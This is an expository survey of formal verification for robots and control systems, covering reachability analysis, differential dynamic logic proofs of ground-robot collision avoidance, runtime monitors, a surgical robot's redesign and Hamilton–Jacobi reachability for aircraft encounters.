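# Formal verification of simple robots and control systems: the early results and their limits

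## What a safety proof about a robot consists of

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, usually with a computer carrying out or checking the steps. Engineers first applied it to digital circuits, communication protocols and software. From the early 1990s, computer scientists and control engineers extended it to robots, cars, aircraft and the controllers that steer them. For these machines the requirement is usually safety, meaning that the machine never enters a state its designers want to exclude, such as a collision.

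Every safety proof about a robot has three parts: a model, a specification, and an argument that covers every behaviour the model allows. The model describes mathematically the controller, which makes the decisions, and the plant, which is the physical thing under control, represented by equations of motion. The specification states precisely what must always, or never, happen. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, add a model of the environment and ask whether the controller and plant together behave as desired in all environment scenarios.

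A safety proof covers all of a robot's possible runs. Testing can't, because even a simple robot has infinitely many and a test covers only those that somebody performs. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2022) simulated a small invented system with four modes from 5,000 random starting points, and one of the modes came up in only 6 runs. They report that in a more realistic system, nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

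Testing can use the real robot on a real floor, while a proof has only equations. It can also work with a loosely worded requirement. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) points out that "a robot should not collide with obstacles" leaves open whether some collisions are acceptable. A specification for a proof has to settle such questions in advance, as a logical formula.

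### A thermostat with two modes

*HyTech* (Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi, 1997) uses a thermostat example small enough to work through by hand. Its temperatures are unrealistically low, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Here x is the temperature in degrees and x′ is its rate of change in degrees per minute.

- Heater on: x′ = 5 − x. The heater goes off when x reaches 3.
- Heater off: x′ = −x. The heater goes on when x falls to 1.

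At the start the heater is on and the temperature is 2 degrees. The specification is that the temperature always stays between 1 and 3.

The state of a system consists of the values that describe it at one moment. For a robot these might be position and speed; for the thermostat they are the temperature and the heater's mode. Because the mode jumps while the temperature changes smoothly, the thermostat is a hybrid system, one that combines discrete decisions by software with continuous physical motion. The controller is only a rule about switching at 1 and 3, so predicting the temperature also requires equations for the room. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) describes a dependence in both directions, in which the controller's mode determines how the plant moves and the plant's movement triggers the next change of mode. Analysing the controller and the plant together over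 time is called analysing the closed loop.

One way to prove the bound is to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system can get into from its permitted starting states. The procedure begins with those starting states. It adds every state the system can drift into as time passes, then every state it can jump to by switching, and repeats these two steps until neither adds anything.

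| Operation | Temperatures reached, heater on | Temperatures reached, heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | none |
| Time passes | 2 to 3 | none |
| Heater switches off at 3 | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Time passes | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Heater switches on at 1 | 1, and 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Time passes | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Heater switches off at 3 | nothing new | nothing new |

The reachable set is every temperature from 1 to 3, in both modes. It contains no unsafe state, so the six-step calculation proves that the thermostat is safe for an unlimited time. *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as a generalisation of numerical simulation that follows sets of states instead of single states.

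The other way is to guess an invariant and check it. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. One example is "x is between 1 and 3". It holds at the start, where x is 2. Switching the heater on or off preserves it because switching does not change the temperature. The passage of time also preserves it. While the heater is on, 5 − x is positive, so the temperature can only rise, and the heater goes off at 3. While the heater is off, the temperature can only fall, and the heater goes on at 1. This proof uses only the sign of each rate of change, so it does not require solving any equations.

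Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, give an example closer to a robot. A cart moves along a line and must stay between −2 and 2. Its controller acts at least once every half second. At position 1 or beyond it drives the cart left at speed 1, at −1 or beyond it drives it right at speed 1, and in between it may choose any speed up to 1 in either direction. The invariant is again the specification, together with a bound on speed. The cart travels at most half a unit in half a second, so if the controller acts when the cart is between −1 and 1, the cart gets no further than 1.5 from the centre before the controller acts again. If the cart is further out, the controller sends it back toward the centre. The proof holds for any choice of speeds in the middle, so it covers infinitely many controllers.

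Often the specification is too weak to serve as its own invariant. In *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems*, Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues (1995) analyse a water tank whose level must stay between 1 and 12 inches. The level rises by 1 inch per second with the pump on and falls by 2 with it off, and the pump responds to a signal only after two seconds. The monitor signals "off" at 10 inches and "on" at 5. The level never exceeds 12 in any run, but that condition alone does not exclude a state in which the level is 12 and the pump stays on, from which the level would rise past 12. To exclude that state, the proof needs the stronger condition that while an "off" signal is pending, the level equals 10 plus the number of seconds since the signal. This gives 12 after two seconds, when the pump stops. While an "on" signal is pending, the level is 5 minus twice the number of seconds since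 the signal, which gives 1 when the pump starts. Finding such conditions is most of the work in proofs by invariant, and in harder systems it takes a person who understands why the design works.

### Over-approximation and false alarms

Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi built HyTech, a program that computes reachable sets automatically. It works with straight-edged sets and needs rates of change that do not depend on the temperature, so it could not use the thermostat's equations directly. The three therefore replaced each equation with a range of rates. Between 1 and 3 degrees, 5 − x lies between 2 and 4, so in the relaxed model the heated room may warm at any rate from 2 to 4 degrees per minute. Similarly, the unheated room may cool at any rate from 1 to 3 degrees per minute.

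The relaxed thermostat can do everything the original can and much more. Its reachable set is therefore an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and is usually larger. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, neither does the true set. A method is sound if whatever it declares safe is safe in the model, so checking an over-approximation is sound however much larger it is than the true set.

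Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi used the relaxed model to prove that the heater runs for less than two thirds of the first hour. They added a clock for the elapsed time and a stopwatch that runs only while the heater is on. In the relaxed model, the first climb, from 2 to 3 degrees, takes between 15 and 30 seconds, and the fall back to 1 degree takes between 40 seconds and two minutes. Later climbs and falls add more possible states, and HyTech needed 73 rounds before a round added no new ones. No state in the final set had the stopwatch at 40 minutes or more when the clock was at 60 minutes.

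Enlarging the model can produce false alarms. When HyTech checked the same requirement over the first two minutes, it reported a violation in which the room warms for 30 seconds, cools for 40 and warms for another 50, so the heater is on for exactly two thirds of the time. The original thermostat cannot do this. Under its equations, the first climb takes about 24 seconds and the fall about 66, so the heater is on for roughly 54 of the 120 seconds. The violation occurs only in the relaxed model, when the room warms as slowly and cools as fast as the range permits.

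A false alarm does not settle whether the system is safe, and the usual remedy is a tighter approximation. For the heater's total running time in the first hour, the crude ranges gave an upper bound of 36 minutes. Splitting the heating mode in two at 2 degrees, with a narrower range for each half, lowered the bound to 33⅓ minutes. A different translation, which replaces the temperature with the time since the last switch, gave 23.51 minutes, and solving the equations exactly gives about 23.3. If the limit were 30 minutes, the first two bounds would produce false alarms and the third would prove the thermostat safe. Tighter approximations generally take more computation, and Doyen and colleagues call the trade-off between running time and accuracy a central problem of the field.

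### Hybrid automata and undecidability

A diagram of the thermostat's modes, with equations attached to each mode and conditions attached to each switch between modes, is a hybrid automaton. *Hybrid Automata* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1993) introduced the idea as a generalisation of timed automata, in which the only continuous quantities are clocks. The software tool HyTech made it practical for small designs. Its users analysed robot controllers, an aircraft landing gear and a steam boiler, and could also use it to calculate design values. For one railway crossing, HyTech found that the gate closes in time if and only if the controller receives its warning before the train is 287 7/9 metres away. A five-second timer that runs 10 per cent slow takes 5.56 seconds, and a train at 50 metres per second covers 277.8 metres in that time. The gate must be shut when the train is still 10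 metres away, which brings the total to 287.8 metres.

The method was known from the beginning to have a limit. The reachability problem is to determine whether a system can get from its starting states to a given set of unsafe states. Alur and colleagues noted in 1993 that this is undecidable even for very restricted hybrid automata, meaning that no algorithm halts with the right answer for every one of them. In the 1995 paper by Alur and colleagues, the proof uses clocks running at two different speeds to simulate a machine with two counters, storing the number n as the clock reading 1/2ⁿ. An algorithm that always decided reachability could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which is impossible.

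*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) shows that reachability is decidable if each quantity changes at a rate within a fixed range, independently of the others, and is given a new value whenever that range changes. It also shows that adding a single stopwatch, which can pause and resume, to an automaton with ordinary clocks makes the problem undecidable. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that nonlinear equations of motion make the problem undecidable even without switching.

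So no automatic verifier can work for every system. Individual proofs are still possible. The heater model contains a stopwatch that pauses and resumes, which puts it outside the decidable class, yet HyTech finished the calculation in 73 rounds. Alur and colleagues showed that their procedures give correct answers whenever they stop, and that they do stop on many typical examples. When a calculation would run forever, over-approximation can make it stop. Alur and colleagues analyzed a gas burner that may leak for up to a second at a time, with at least 30 seconds between leaks. Each round of the exact calculation adds the possibility of one more leak, so they had to complete it by induction. An approximate version, which discards any boundary that is still moving from one round to the next, finished in three steps and 0.2 seconds.

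More recent work suggests that part of the difficulty comes from assuming perfect precision. A counter stored as 1/2ⁿ needs a clock that is exact to any number of digits, and no physical clock is. In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) consider only claims that a hybrid system can reach some target and that stay true under sufficiently small disturbances. They proved that every such claim has a proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for hybrid systems, and that a computer can find it. Platzer and Qian have a matching result for safety over a bounded time when the motion follows polynomial equations. For a given size of disturbance, their algorithm either produces a proof of safety or correctly reports that the system is not safe under a disturbance of that size.

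In practice, memory and computing time are the more immediate limits. Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi remark that if a computation runs out of memory, it is of little value to know that it would have finished with unlimited resources. According to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, by 2022 tools that propagate sets could handle more than a billion state variables for purely linear motion, hundreds for linear motion with switching, and only tens for nonlinear motion. Most robots that turn, slide or fly move nonlinearly.

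### The model and the world

A safety proof is about a model of the system. Mitsch and colleagues state explicitly that a proof can show that the model has no errors but not that it is realistic. The thermostat is safe partly because in its model the heater switches at exactly 3 degrees, with no delay and no thermometer error. The water tank's model is more realistic because it includes a two-second pump delay. But if the real pump takes three seconds, the level climbs to 13 inches after the signal at 10, and the tank is empty within two and a half seconds of the signal at 5. The proof is still correct for a pump with a two-second delay. To discover the problem, someone has to time the real pump or install a monitor that compares the tank's behaviour with the model while the tank is running.

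## A ground robot proved not to hit obstacles

The dynamic window method, published by Fox, Burgard and Thrun in 1997, steers a wheeled robot around obstacles. In each short cycle the robot considers pairs of a forward speed and a turning speed, each of which would take it along a circular arc. It discards the pairs it could not reach within a short time and those from which it could not stop before the nearest obstacle. From the rest it picks the pair that best serves its goal.

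Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot driving this way never hits a stationary obstacle, and then extended the proof to moving obstacles and faulty measurements. They left out the last step, choosing the best pair, and proved that every remaining pair is safe, so the result holds however the robot chooses. Earlier, Täubig and colleagues had used a theorem prover to show that a C program implements the method correctly, but they reasoned about the robot's motion with pen and paper.

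### The model, line by line

Mitsch and colleagues wrote their model in differential dynamic logic, which describes a hybrid system as a hybrid program. A hybrid program looks like ordinary code, but it can also contain differential equations and leave choices open. The instruction `x := *` gives x any value, `α ∪ β` runs one of two programs, and `α*` repeats a program any number of times. The test `?F` discards every run in which F is false at that point.

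In the model below, p is the robot's position, v its speed, a its acceleration and d the direction it faces. The robot turns at rate ω on an arc of radius r, and an obstacle is at position o. Four limits are fixed: A is the maximum acceleration, b the braking power, Ω the maximum turning rate and ε the longest time between two decisions.

| Part of the model | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(control; motion)*` | The controller decides, the robot moves, and this repeats any number of times. |
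| Control, first option: `a := −b` | Brake fully. No test stands in front of this option, so it is always available. |
| Control, second option: `?v = 0; a := 0; ω := 0` | If the robot is standing still, it may stay where it is. |
| Control, third option: `a := A; ω := *; ?−Ω ≤ ω ≤ Ω; r := *; o := (*, *); ?curve ∧ safe` | Accelerate fully along a new arc, with any turning rate up to the limit, if the conditions "curve" and "safe" both hold. |
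| `curve`: r ≠ 0 and rω = v | The radius, the turning rate and the speed fit together. |
| `safe`: distance from p to o > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) | The obstacle is far enough away. |
| `motion`: `t := 0; {t′ = 1, p′ = vd, v′ = a, d′ = ωd⊥, ω′ = a/r & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}` | A clock starts at zero. The robot moves in the direction it faces, and its speed and direction change as the controller has chosen. The conditions after "&" keep the robot from rolling backwards and return control after at most ε seconds. |

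The instruction `o := (*, *)` places the obstacle at an arbitrary point in the plane. A real controller would search its sensor data for the nearest obstacle. The proof has to hold for every possible value of `o`, so it covers the nearest obstacle without describing the search. The model treats the robot as a single point, and a user of the result accounts for the robot's real shape by enlarging the obstacles to match.

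The logic also has two kinds of statement about programs. `[α]P` means that P is true after every run of α, and `⟨α⟩P` means that P is true after at least one run. Safety statements use `[α]P`. The theorem for stationary obstacles has the form `start → [model] (distance > 0)`. This means that if the robot starts at rest, its distance to every obstacle stays above zero, however often the loop repeats and whichever options the controller takes. The proof keeps the limits A, b, Ω and ε as symbols instead of giving them specific values, so it covers both a slow vacuum cleaner and a fast delivery cart.

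KeYmaera is the theorem prover for this logic, and KeYmaera X is its successor. Both repeatedly break a statement about a hybrid program into statements about its parts, until only ordinary arithmetic formulas remain, which a computer can decide. Researchers have also used this logic on aircraft collision avoidance.

### Deriving the safe distance

Suppose the robot drives straight at a wall with speed v. If it brakes at rate b, it stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b).

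That would be enough if the controller could react at once. In the worst case it has just decided to accelerate and cannot decide again for ε seconds. In that time the robot travels εv + Aε²/2, and its speed rises to v + Aε. Braking from the higher speed takes

(v + Aε)²/2b = v²/2b + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv).

Adding the distance travelled before the brakes came on gives the condition in the model:

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

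For example, a robot might move at 1 m/s, accelerate and brake at up to 1 m/s², and make a new control decision at least every 0.05 seconds. It needs 0.5 m to stop, and the delay between decisions adds about 0.1 m, so it may accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is more than about 0.60 m away. Doubling the braking power would reduce this distance to 0.33 m. Doubling the acceleration instead would increase it only to 0.66 m, because the robot can accelerate for at most 0.05 seconds before it has to decide again.

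### How the invariant carries the proof

The specification requires the distance to every obstacle to be above zero. As with the water tank, this is too weak to be its own invariant. A robot one centimetre from a wall and heading for it at 1 m/s has not collided yet, but it will. The proof uses the stronger condition that the distance to every obstacle is greater than v²/2b, the distance the robot needs to stop.

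At the start the robot is at rest, so the condition asks only that it is not already touching anything. Each of the controller's three options then preserves it:

- While the robot brakes, v²/2b shrinks by exactly the distance driven. The gap to the obstacle cannot shrink faster than that.
- While the robot stands still, nothing changes.
- If the robot accelerates, the test "safe" has already set aside enough room for ε seconds of acceleration and for braking from the higher speed.

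The robot drives in arcs, but the argument so far assumes a straight line. A formula for its position on an arc contains sines and cosines, which would put the arithmetic beyond what a computer can decide. Mitsch and colleagues avoided solving the equations of motion by using differential invariants, conditions that one can verify by comparing rates of change.

The most important of these conditions is that the robot stays inside a square centred on the point where it made its last decision, with a half-width equal to the distance it has driven since then. Another differential invariant establishes that the direction d always has length 1, so neither of the robot's coordinates can change faster than v. The half-width grows at exactly v, so the robot cannot leave the square on any arc, and the straight-line distance is enough.

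The square makes the rule stricter than necessary. The model measures distance as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, so an obstacle diagonally ahead may have to be up to 1.41 times as far away as one straight ahead. The excess is greater when the robot drives in a tight circle. Mitsch and colleagues describe a robot that drives at 4 m/s around a circle two metres in circumference and makes a decision once a second. It never gets more than 0.64 m from where it started, but the rule requires at least 4 m of free space. For such cases, they proved the safety of a second rule based on the obstacle's distance from the arc itself.

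KeYmaera carried out 85 per cent of the proof steps automatically. People supplied the invariants and differential invariants, and removed terms and variables to keep the arithmetic manageable. Most of the other manual steps were simple rearrangements that KeYmaera could not yet automate.

### Who is to blame for a collision

No controller can prevent every collision with moving obstacles, because a robot standing in a corner cannot avoid a cart that drives into it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore define a robot as safe if it can never be to blame for a collision. They proved four versions of this property, which differ in what the robot must guarantee and what it may assume about the obstacles.

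| Notion | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles | Collisions for which the robot is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle. | They never move. | All of them |
| Passive safety | It touches nothing while it is moving. | Their speed is at most V. | Those that happen while the robot is moving |
| Passive friendly safety | It is passively safe, and where it stops it leaves obstacles enough room to stop too. | Their speed is at most V, they brake at rate b₀ or better, and they react within τ seconds. | Those that happen while the robot is moving, and those an obstacle had no room to avoid |
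| Passive orientation safety | While moving, it touches nothing that it could see when it chose its arc, and it can stop before leaving the area it saw. | Their speed is at most V. | Those that happen while the robot is moving, unless the obstacle came from outside its view |

Passive safety allows an obstacle to turn, stop or head straight for the robot, as long as its speed stays below V. The robot needs a larger distance than for static safety because the obstacle can approach for the whole time the robot takes to stop, which is ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds. With the numbers above, that is 1.1 seconds, so an obstacle moving at up to 1 m/s adds 1.1 m, and the required distance rises from about 0.60 m to about 1.70 m. These values are calculated from the formulas because the article's list of distances for passive safety repeats the static ones.

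The larger distance makes the robot slower. With 1.25 m of clearance, as in a corridor, its top speed falls from 1.48 m/s among stationary obstacles to 0.77 m/s among moving ones. With 0.25 m, as in a doorway, it falls from 0.61 to about 0.12 m/s. A robot with twice the acceleration and braking power but a delay of 0.1 seconds could not enter the doorway if obstacles might move at 2 m/s, because the formula would require 0.42 m of clearance even from a standstill.

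If everything that moves is passively safe, nothing collides. Otherwise, passive safety still allows a robot to pull out in front of a fast cart and stop there, and the collision that follows counts as the cart's fault. Passive friendly safety rules this out by adding the obstacle's stopping distance, V²/2b₀ + τV, to the required separation. For a cart that moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and takes half a second to react, this adds a metre, for a total of about 2.70 m.

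The proof for the friendly version is also harder because it must show both that the robot's choices are safe and that the obstacle has at least one way to stop without a collision. Mitsch and colleagues had to refine their model of the obstacle because the simpler model let it change its speed instantly. It could then always avoid a collision by stopping, which would have made the guarantee meaningless.

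Passive orientation safety is for robots that cannot see behind them. Under plain passive safety, a robot with something close behind it has to stop, even if it could drive away. The orientation version makes the robot responsible only for what it can see, but forbids it to drive into places it has not seen. On an arc of radius r, a robot with a field of view of angle γ leaves the visible area after a distance γr, so its stopping distance must be shorter than γr. With a 90-degree view and the numbers above, a robot at 1 m/s may not take a curve with a radius below about 0.38 m. Passive orientation safety suits roads with lanes, where other drivers can tell which way a vehicle is facing and what it can see.

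### Allowing for errors

The first models assume that the robot knows its position and speed exactly and that its brakes do what the controller commands. Mitsch and colleagues removed these assumptions one at a time and proved passive safety again after each change:

- If the measured position may be wrong by up to some amount, the robot adds that amount to the safe distance.
- If the measured speed may be wrong, the robot calculates with the highest speed consistent with the measurement.
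- If the floor may be slippery, the robot calculates with the weakest braking it might get. When braking may fall to half strength, the distance in the example with moving obstacles rises from 1.70 m to 3.30 m.
- If obstacles make their decisions at other times than the robot, the distance stays the same.

A further proof covers any number of obstacles at once, each with its own maximum speed, so the robot need not assume that a parked car can move as fast as a running child. The proof uses quantified differential dynamic logic, which extends differential dynamic logic with statements about all objects of a kind.

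The proof needs a firm upper limit on each of these errors. A position sensor that is usually accurate to 10 cm but occasionally wrong by two metres has a limit of two metres. A user may choose a smaller limit that holds with, say, 95 per cent probability, but then the guarantee is also only probabilistic.

### Reaching a goal

A robot that never moves satisfies every safety theorem above. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved liveness properties, meaning that something desirable eventually happens. These are harder to prove because an obstacle could stay within its speed limit and still move to block each new path the robot finds.

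The liveness proofs cover two situations, both with the robot on a straight line. In the first, no obstacles are present and the robot has to stop inside a small region around a waypoint on its planned route. It can do this if it approaches slowly enough for the size of the region. At 0.5 m/s, with the brakes and delay of the earlier example, the region has to be more than 15 cm long. In the second, the robot has to cross an intersection while an obstacle crosses on the other road. The proof assumes that the obstacle never drops below some minimum speed, because an obstacle that stopped in the intersection would block the robot forever.

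These two theorems establish that the robot can reach its goal, but not that it will. A second pair adds deadlines. For the waypoint, the deadline has to allow the robot time to accelerate, cover the distance, stop, and react once. If the robot starts from rest 10 m from the region and approaches at 0.5 m/s, any deadline above about 21 seconds is long enough, and the theorem guarantees that every permitted run meets it.

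### From proof to runtime monitor

Everything proved so far is about models. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to check, while a real machine is running, whether it is behaving as its model allows. The check tests whether some run of the model leads from the previous cycle's values to the current ones. The claim that such a run exists is a statement of the `⟨α⟩` kind.

KeYmaera X turns the question of whether the model allows a step into a list of inequalities between old and new values, and proves that the model allows any step that satisfies them. The robot's computer then only has to evaluate the inequalities in each cycle, using a program called a monitor. It could not check the step by running the model itself, because the model contains open choices and differential equations.

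A controller monitor checks the robot's decisions. For the ground robot with moving obstacles, it accepts full braking, standing still, or a new arc with a permitted acceleration and enough distance. In the earlier example, it accepts a command to accelerate when the nearest obstacle is 1.8 m away and rejects it at 1.6 m. After a rejection the robot brakes, and it still has room because stopping takes 1.5 m, including the obstacle's approach. Any software may propose the commands, including unverified route planners. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* uses the same monitors to limit which actions a learning agent may take.

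A model monitor also checks the motion. Fulton and Platzer give one for a car on a straight road whose acceleration may deviate by a bounded disturbance. If the car starts at position p with speed v and accelerates at rate A for t seconds with disturbance d, it should end up at position p + vt + (A + d)t²/2 with speed v + (A + d)t. If the measurements do not fit these equations, the car is no longer behaving like the model.

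When a monitor's check fails, the robot switches to a fallback action, usually braking. The fallback is provably safe only if the real motion can deviate from the model by no more than a known amount and the safe distance already includes a margin for that amount. Otherwise, Mitsch and Platzer promise only that the robot will try to limit the harm as early as possible. Suppose a robot's model limits obstacles to 1 m/s, but one approaches at 3 m/s. The monitor detects this at the next measurement and the robot brakes, but the obstacle may arrive before the robot has stopped. Ice on the floor is worse because it weakens the braking that the fallback usually relies on.

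### A safety net for following waypoints

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, changed the safety property and then measured how often a vehicle stays within its model. A planner supplies a route made of lines and arcs, with a range of permitted speeds for each waypoint. The vehicle must stay within a band around the route and, whenever it is close to a waypoint, within that waypoint's speed range. The proof assumes that the route is free of obstacles, which the planner is responsible for ensuring.

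This division let them prove liveness in two dimensions, which Mitsch and colleagues had not done. As long as the vehicle is moving forward and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of permitted accelerations brings it to the waypoint at a permitted speed. The band also allows for small differences between the model's simple equations and a real car's motion.

The safety proof took 279 manual interactions and about 54,000 automatic steps, and the liveness proof took 589 manual interactions and about 226,000 automatic steps. The finished proofs run in 23 and 73 seconds, respectively. VeriPhy then translated the monitor into machine code, with proofs that the translation preserves the guarantee. This work uses several provers. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project page from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, KeYmaera X handles the safety of the model and Isabelle/HOL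 handles the computer's rounding of numbers.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the monitor on three tracks in AirSim, a car simulator whose physics they had not written, with a tolerance of one metre. A bang-bang controller switched between hard left and hard right, and three PD controllers steered more strongly the further the car was from its path. They compared these controllers with amateur human drivers. The table gives the average speed and the share of checks in which the car's motion did not fit the model.

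| Track | Bang-bang | Slowest PD controller | Fastest PD controller | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 4.3 m/s, 37% | 6.3 m/s, 8% | 12.6 m/s, 14% | 9.9 m/s, 41% |
| Tight turns | 3.8 m/s, 19% | 4.0 m/s, 4% | 4.7 m/s, 11% | 9.7 m/s, 21% |
| Large clover | did not finish | 29.5 m/s, 66% | 29.5 m/s, 66% | 28.9 m/s, 48% |

No run violated the safety property. The controllers' decisions failed their check at most 4.7 per cent of the time. The motion failed its own check much more often. On the rectangle and the tight turns, it failed more often when the PD controllers drove faster.

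Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. For the PD controllers, this is true on the first two tracks. On the clover, a track of wide, high-speed curves, the motion of every computer-driven car that finished was outside the model in two thirds of the checks, so the good outcome there is supported by the simulation and very little by the proof. The theorem also assumes perfect measurements, which the monitor received from the simulator but would not have on a real car.

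### What a failed proof revealed about a surgical robot

Proof attempts can also find faults in a design. In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (2013), Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues analysed an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the same instrument, and the robot turns the force of the surgeon's hand into movement. Before the operation, the surgeon marks the permitted region with flat boundaries, and the robot must keep the tip of the instrument inside them.

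Its designers had tested an early version on a cadaver. That version was a nuisance because it slowed all movement near a boundary, including movement away from it. They replaced it with a rule that subtracts only the part of the movement that points at the boundary, and subtracts more of it as the tip gets closer. They knew the calculation behaved irregularly where boundaries meet at sharp angles, but did not know whether this mattered in practice.

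The first proof covered a single boundary and assumed a controller that reacts instantly. When Kouskoulas and colleagues tried to extend the model to any number of boundaries, they could not write it down, because the controller would have had to run through a list of boundaries at every instant. The logic does not allow a program to run inside a differential equation, since no computer could run one at every instant. They therefore added the real robot's delay to the model, up to 18.2 milliseconds between decisions.

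With the delay, the rule was no longer safe even for one boundary. The robot slows the instrument only inside a zone next to the boundary, and a fast-moving tip could cross the whole zone between two decisions. At 10 cm per second, for example, the tip travels 1.8 mm in that time. Whether this could happen in an operation depends on the zone's width and the robot's top speed. Kouskoulas and colleagues redesigned the rule so that the controller predicts the tip's path until the next decision and slows the tip in advance, and they proved the new rule safe for one boundary.

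The proof for several boundaries then failed and produced a counterexample. The controller handles boundaries one after another, and when it cancels movement towards a boundary, it in effect pushes the tip away from it. Where two boundaries meet at an angle of less than 90 degrees, a push away from the second is partly a push towards the first. Correcting for the second could therefore drive the tip through the first, so that the instrument slipped out at the edge where they meet.

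The final design goes back to slowing the whole movement by a common factor, but applies it mainly when the tip is heading for a boundary. Reducing a speed never reverses its direction, so a correction for one boundary can't create movement towards another. Kouskoulas and colleagues used a prover for the quantified logic to prove this version safe for any number of boundaries in any position. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013) reports that the machine-checked proof for just one boundary already had 1,582 steps in 163 branches and took a laptop 19 minutes to check. The safe design also feels different in the hand, because the instrument gradually stops at a boundary and sticks there instead of sliding along it as it did under the subtractive rule.

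## Two aircraft and a following car: computing where safety can still be kept

The ground robot and the surgical robot can stay safe by slowing down. An aircraft has to keep flying, so at a given height it can avoid another aircraft only by turning. Whether a turn comes in time depends on where the other aircraft is, where it is heading and what its pilot does next, and no formula as short as the one for the robot's stopping distance covers all of these. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) used a computer to work out the answer for every situation in advance.

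Their method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, works backwards from collisions, whereas the thermostat calculation worked forwards from the permitted states to find every state the system could reach. The method finds every state from which the controller can no longer be certain of preventing a collision. These states form the backward reachable set. From any state outside it, the controller still has a safe course of action.

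### A game between two aircraft

Mitchell and colleagues treat the encounter as a game in which one aircraft, the evader, tries to avoid a collision and the other, the pursuer, tries to cause one. Real pilots do not try to collide, but a manoeuvre that works against a determined pursuer also works against a careless or confused pilot.

*Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation* (Mitchell, 2007) lists the convenient numbers used in the standard version of the game. Both aircraft fly at 5 m/s and can turn left or right at up to 1 radian (57 degrees) per second, so their tightest circle has a radius of 5 m. They count as colliding if they come within 5 m of each other.

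Describing both aircraft separately takes six numbers, a position in the plane and a heading for each. Only their relative position matters for a collision, so three are enough. Put the evader at the origin, facing along the x-axis. The pursuer is x metres ahead and y metres to the left, and its heading differs from the evader's by the angle ψ. If v is the common speed, u the evader's turning rate and w the pursuer's, with left turns positive, the state changes as follows:

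- x′ = −v + v cos ψ + uy
- y′ = v sin ψ − ux
- ψ′ = w − u

The term −v is there because the evader flies towards whatever lies ahead of it. The sine and cosine terms describe the pursuer's own flight. When the evader turns left, everything around it swings to the right as seen from its cockpit, and the terms with u account for this.

### The equation, term by term

The calculation gives every state a value V, measured in metres. It is the smallest margin that will occur during a given period if both aircraft make their best choices. If V is positive, the evader can keep the aircraft more than 5 m apart. If it is zero or negative, the pursuer can force a collision. The value satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation,

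min{ ∂V/∂t + H, ℓ − V } = 0,

which means that in every state one of the two expressions is zero and the other is not negative.

| Part of the equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ℓ = √(x² + y²) − 5 | The present margin. It is zero or negative during a collision. |
| V_x x′ + V_y y′ + V_ψ ψ′ | How fast the value changes because the aircraft move. V_x is the change in V per metre of x, and V_y and V_ψ are the same for y and ψ. |
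| H | The sum in the previous row, when the evader chooses u to make it as large as possible and the pursuer chooses w to make it as small as possible. |
| ∂V/∂t + H = 0 | If both sides play their best, the value stays the same as time passes, because it already takes their best play into account. |
| ℓ − V = 0 | The value equals the present margin. This holds when the aircraft will never be closer than they are now, for instance when they are flying apart. |
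| V = ℓ at the end of the period | With no time left, the smallest future margin is the present one. |

A program solves the equation on a grid of states. It first sets V equal to ℓ at every grid point and then works backward in time in small steps. At each step it adds H times the step length to V and replaces any result greater than ℓ with ℓ.

Suppose the pursuer is 20 m straight ahead and flying directly at the evader. The margin is 15 m and shrinks by 10 m every second, so a step of 0.1 seconds lowers the value from 15 to 14. Turning makes no difference in this first step, because a turn changes an aircraft's direction at once but its distance from the other aircraft only later. After more steps the value also depends on the headings, so turning starts to matter. The program continues until the region with V ≤ 0 stops growing, and this final region is the unsafe set. It extends far ahead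 of the evader but hardly behind it, because the evader always moves forward.

Without the term ℓ − V, only the distance at the end of the period would count, and an evader could "avoid" a collision by flying through the pursuer and out the other side before time ran out. In their proof, Mitchell and colleagues let the pursuer freeze the motion at any moment, which makes any collision permanent. They proved that this modified game leads to the equation above and that the region where the equation's exact solution is zero or negative is exactly the backward reachable set. An earlier version of the equation worked on a computer but was unsound for some irregularly shaped sets.

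The pursuer also has the advantage of choosing its turn knowing the evader's turn at that moment, though not the evader's future turns. A real opponent would rarely know this much. Mitchell and colleagues deliberately gave the pursuer this advantage because it can make the unsafe set too large but never too small. For the same reason, w can also represent a gust of wind or an uncertain quantity in the model. The result may then be too pessimistic, because the calculation also allows for wind that jumps instantly from one extreme to the other.

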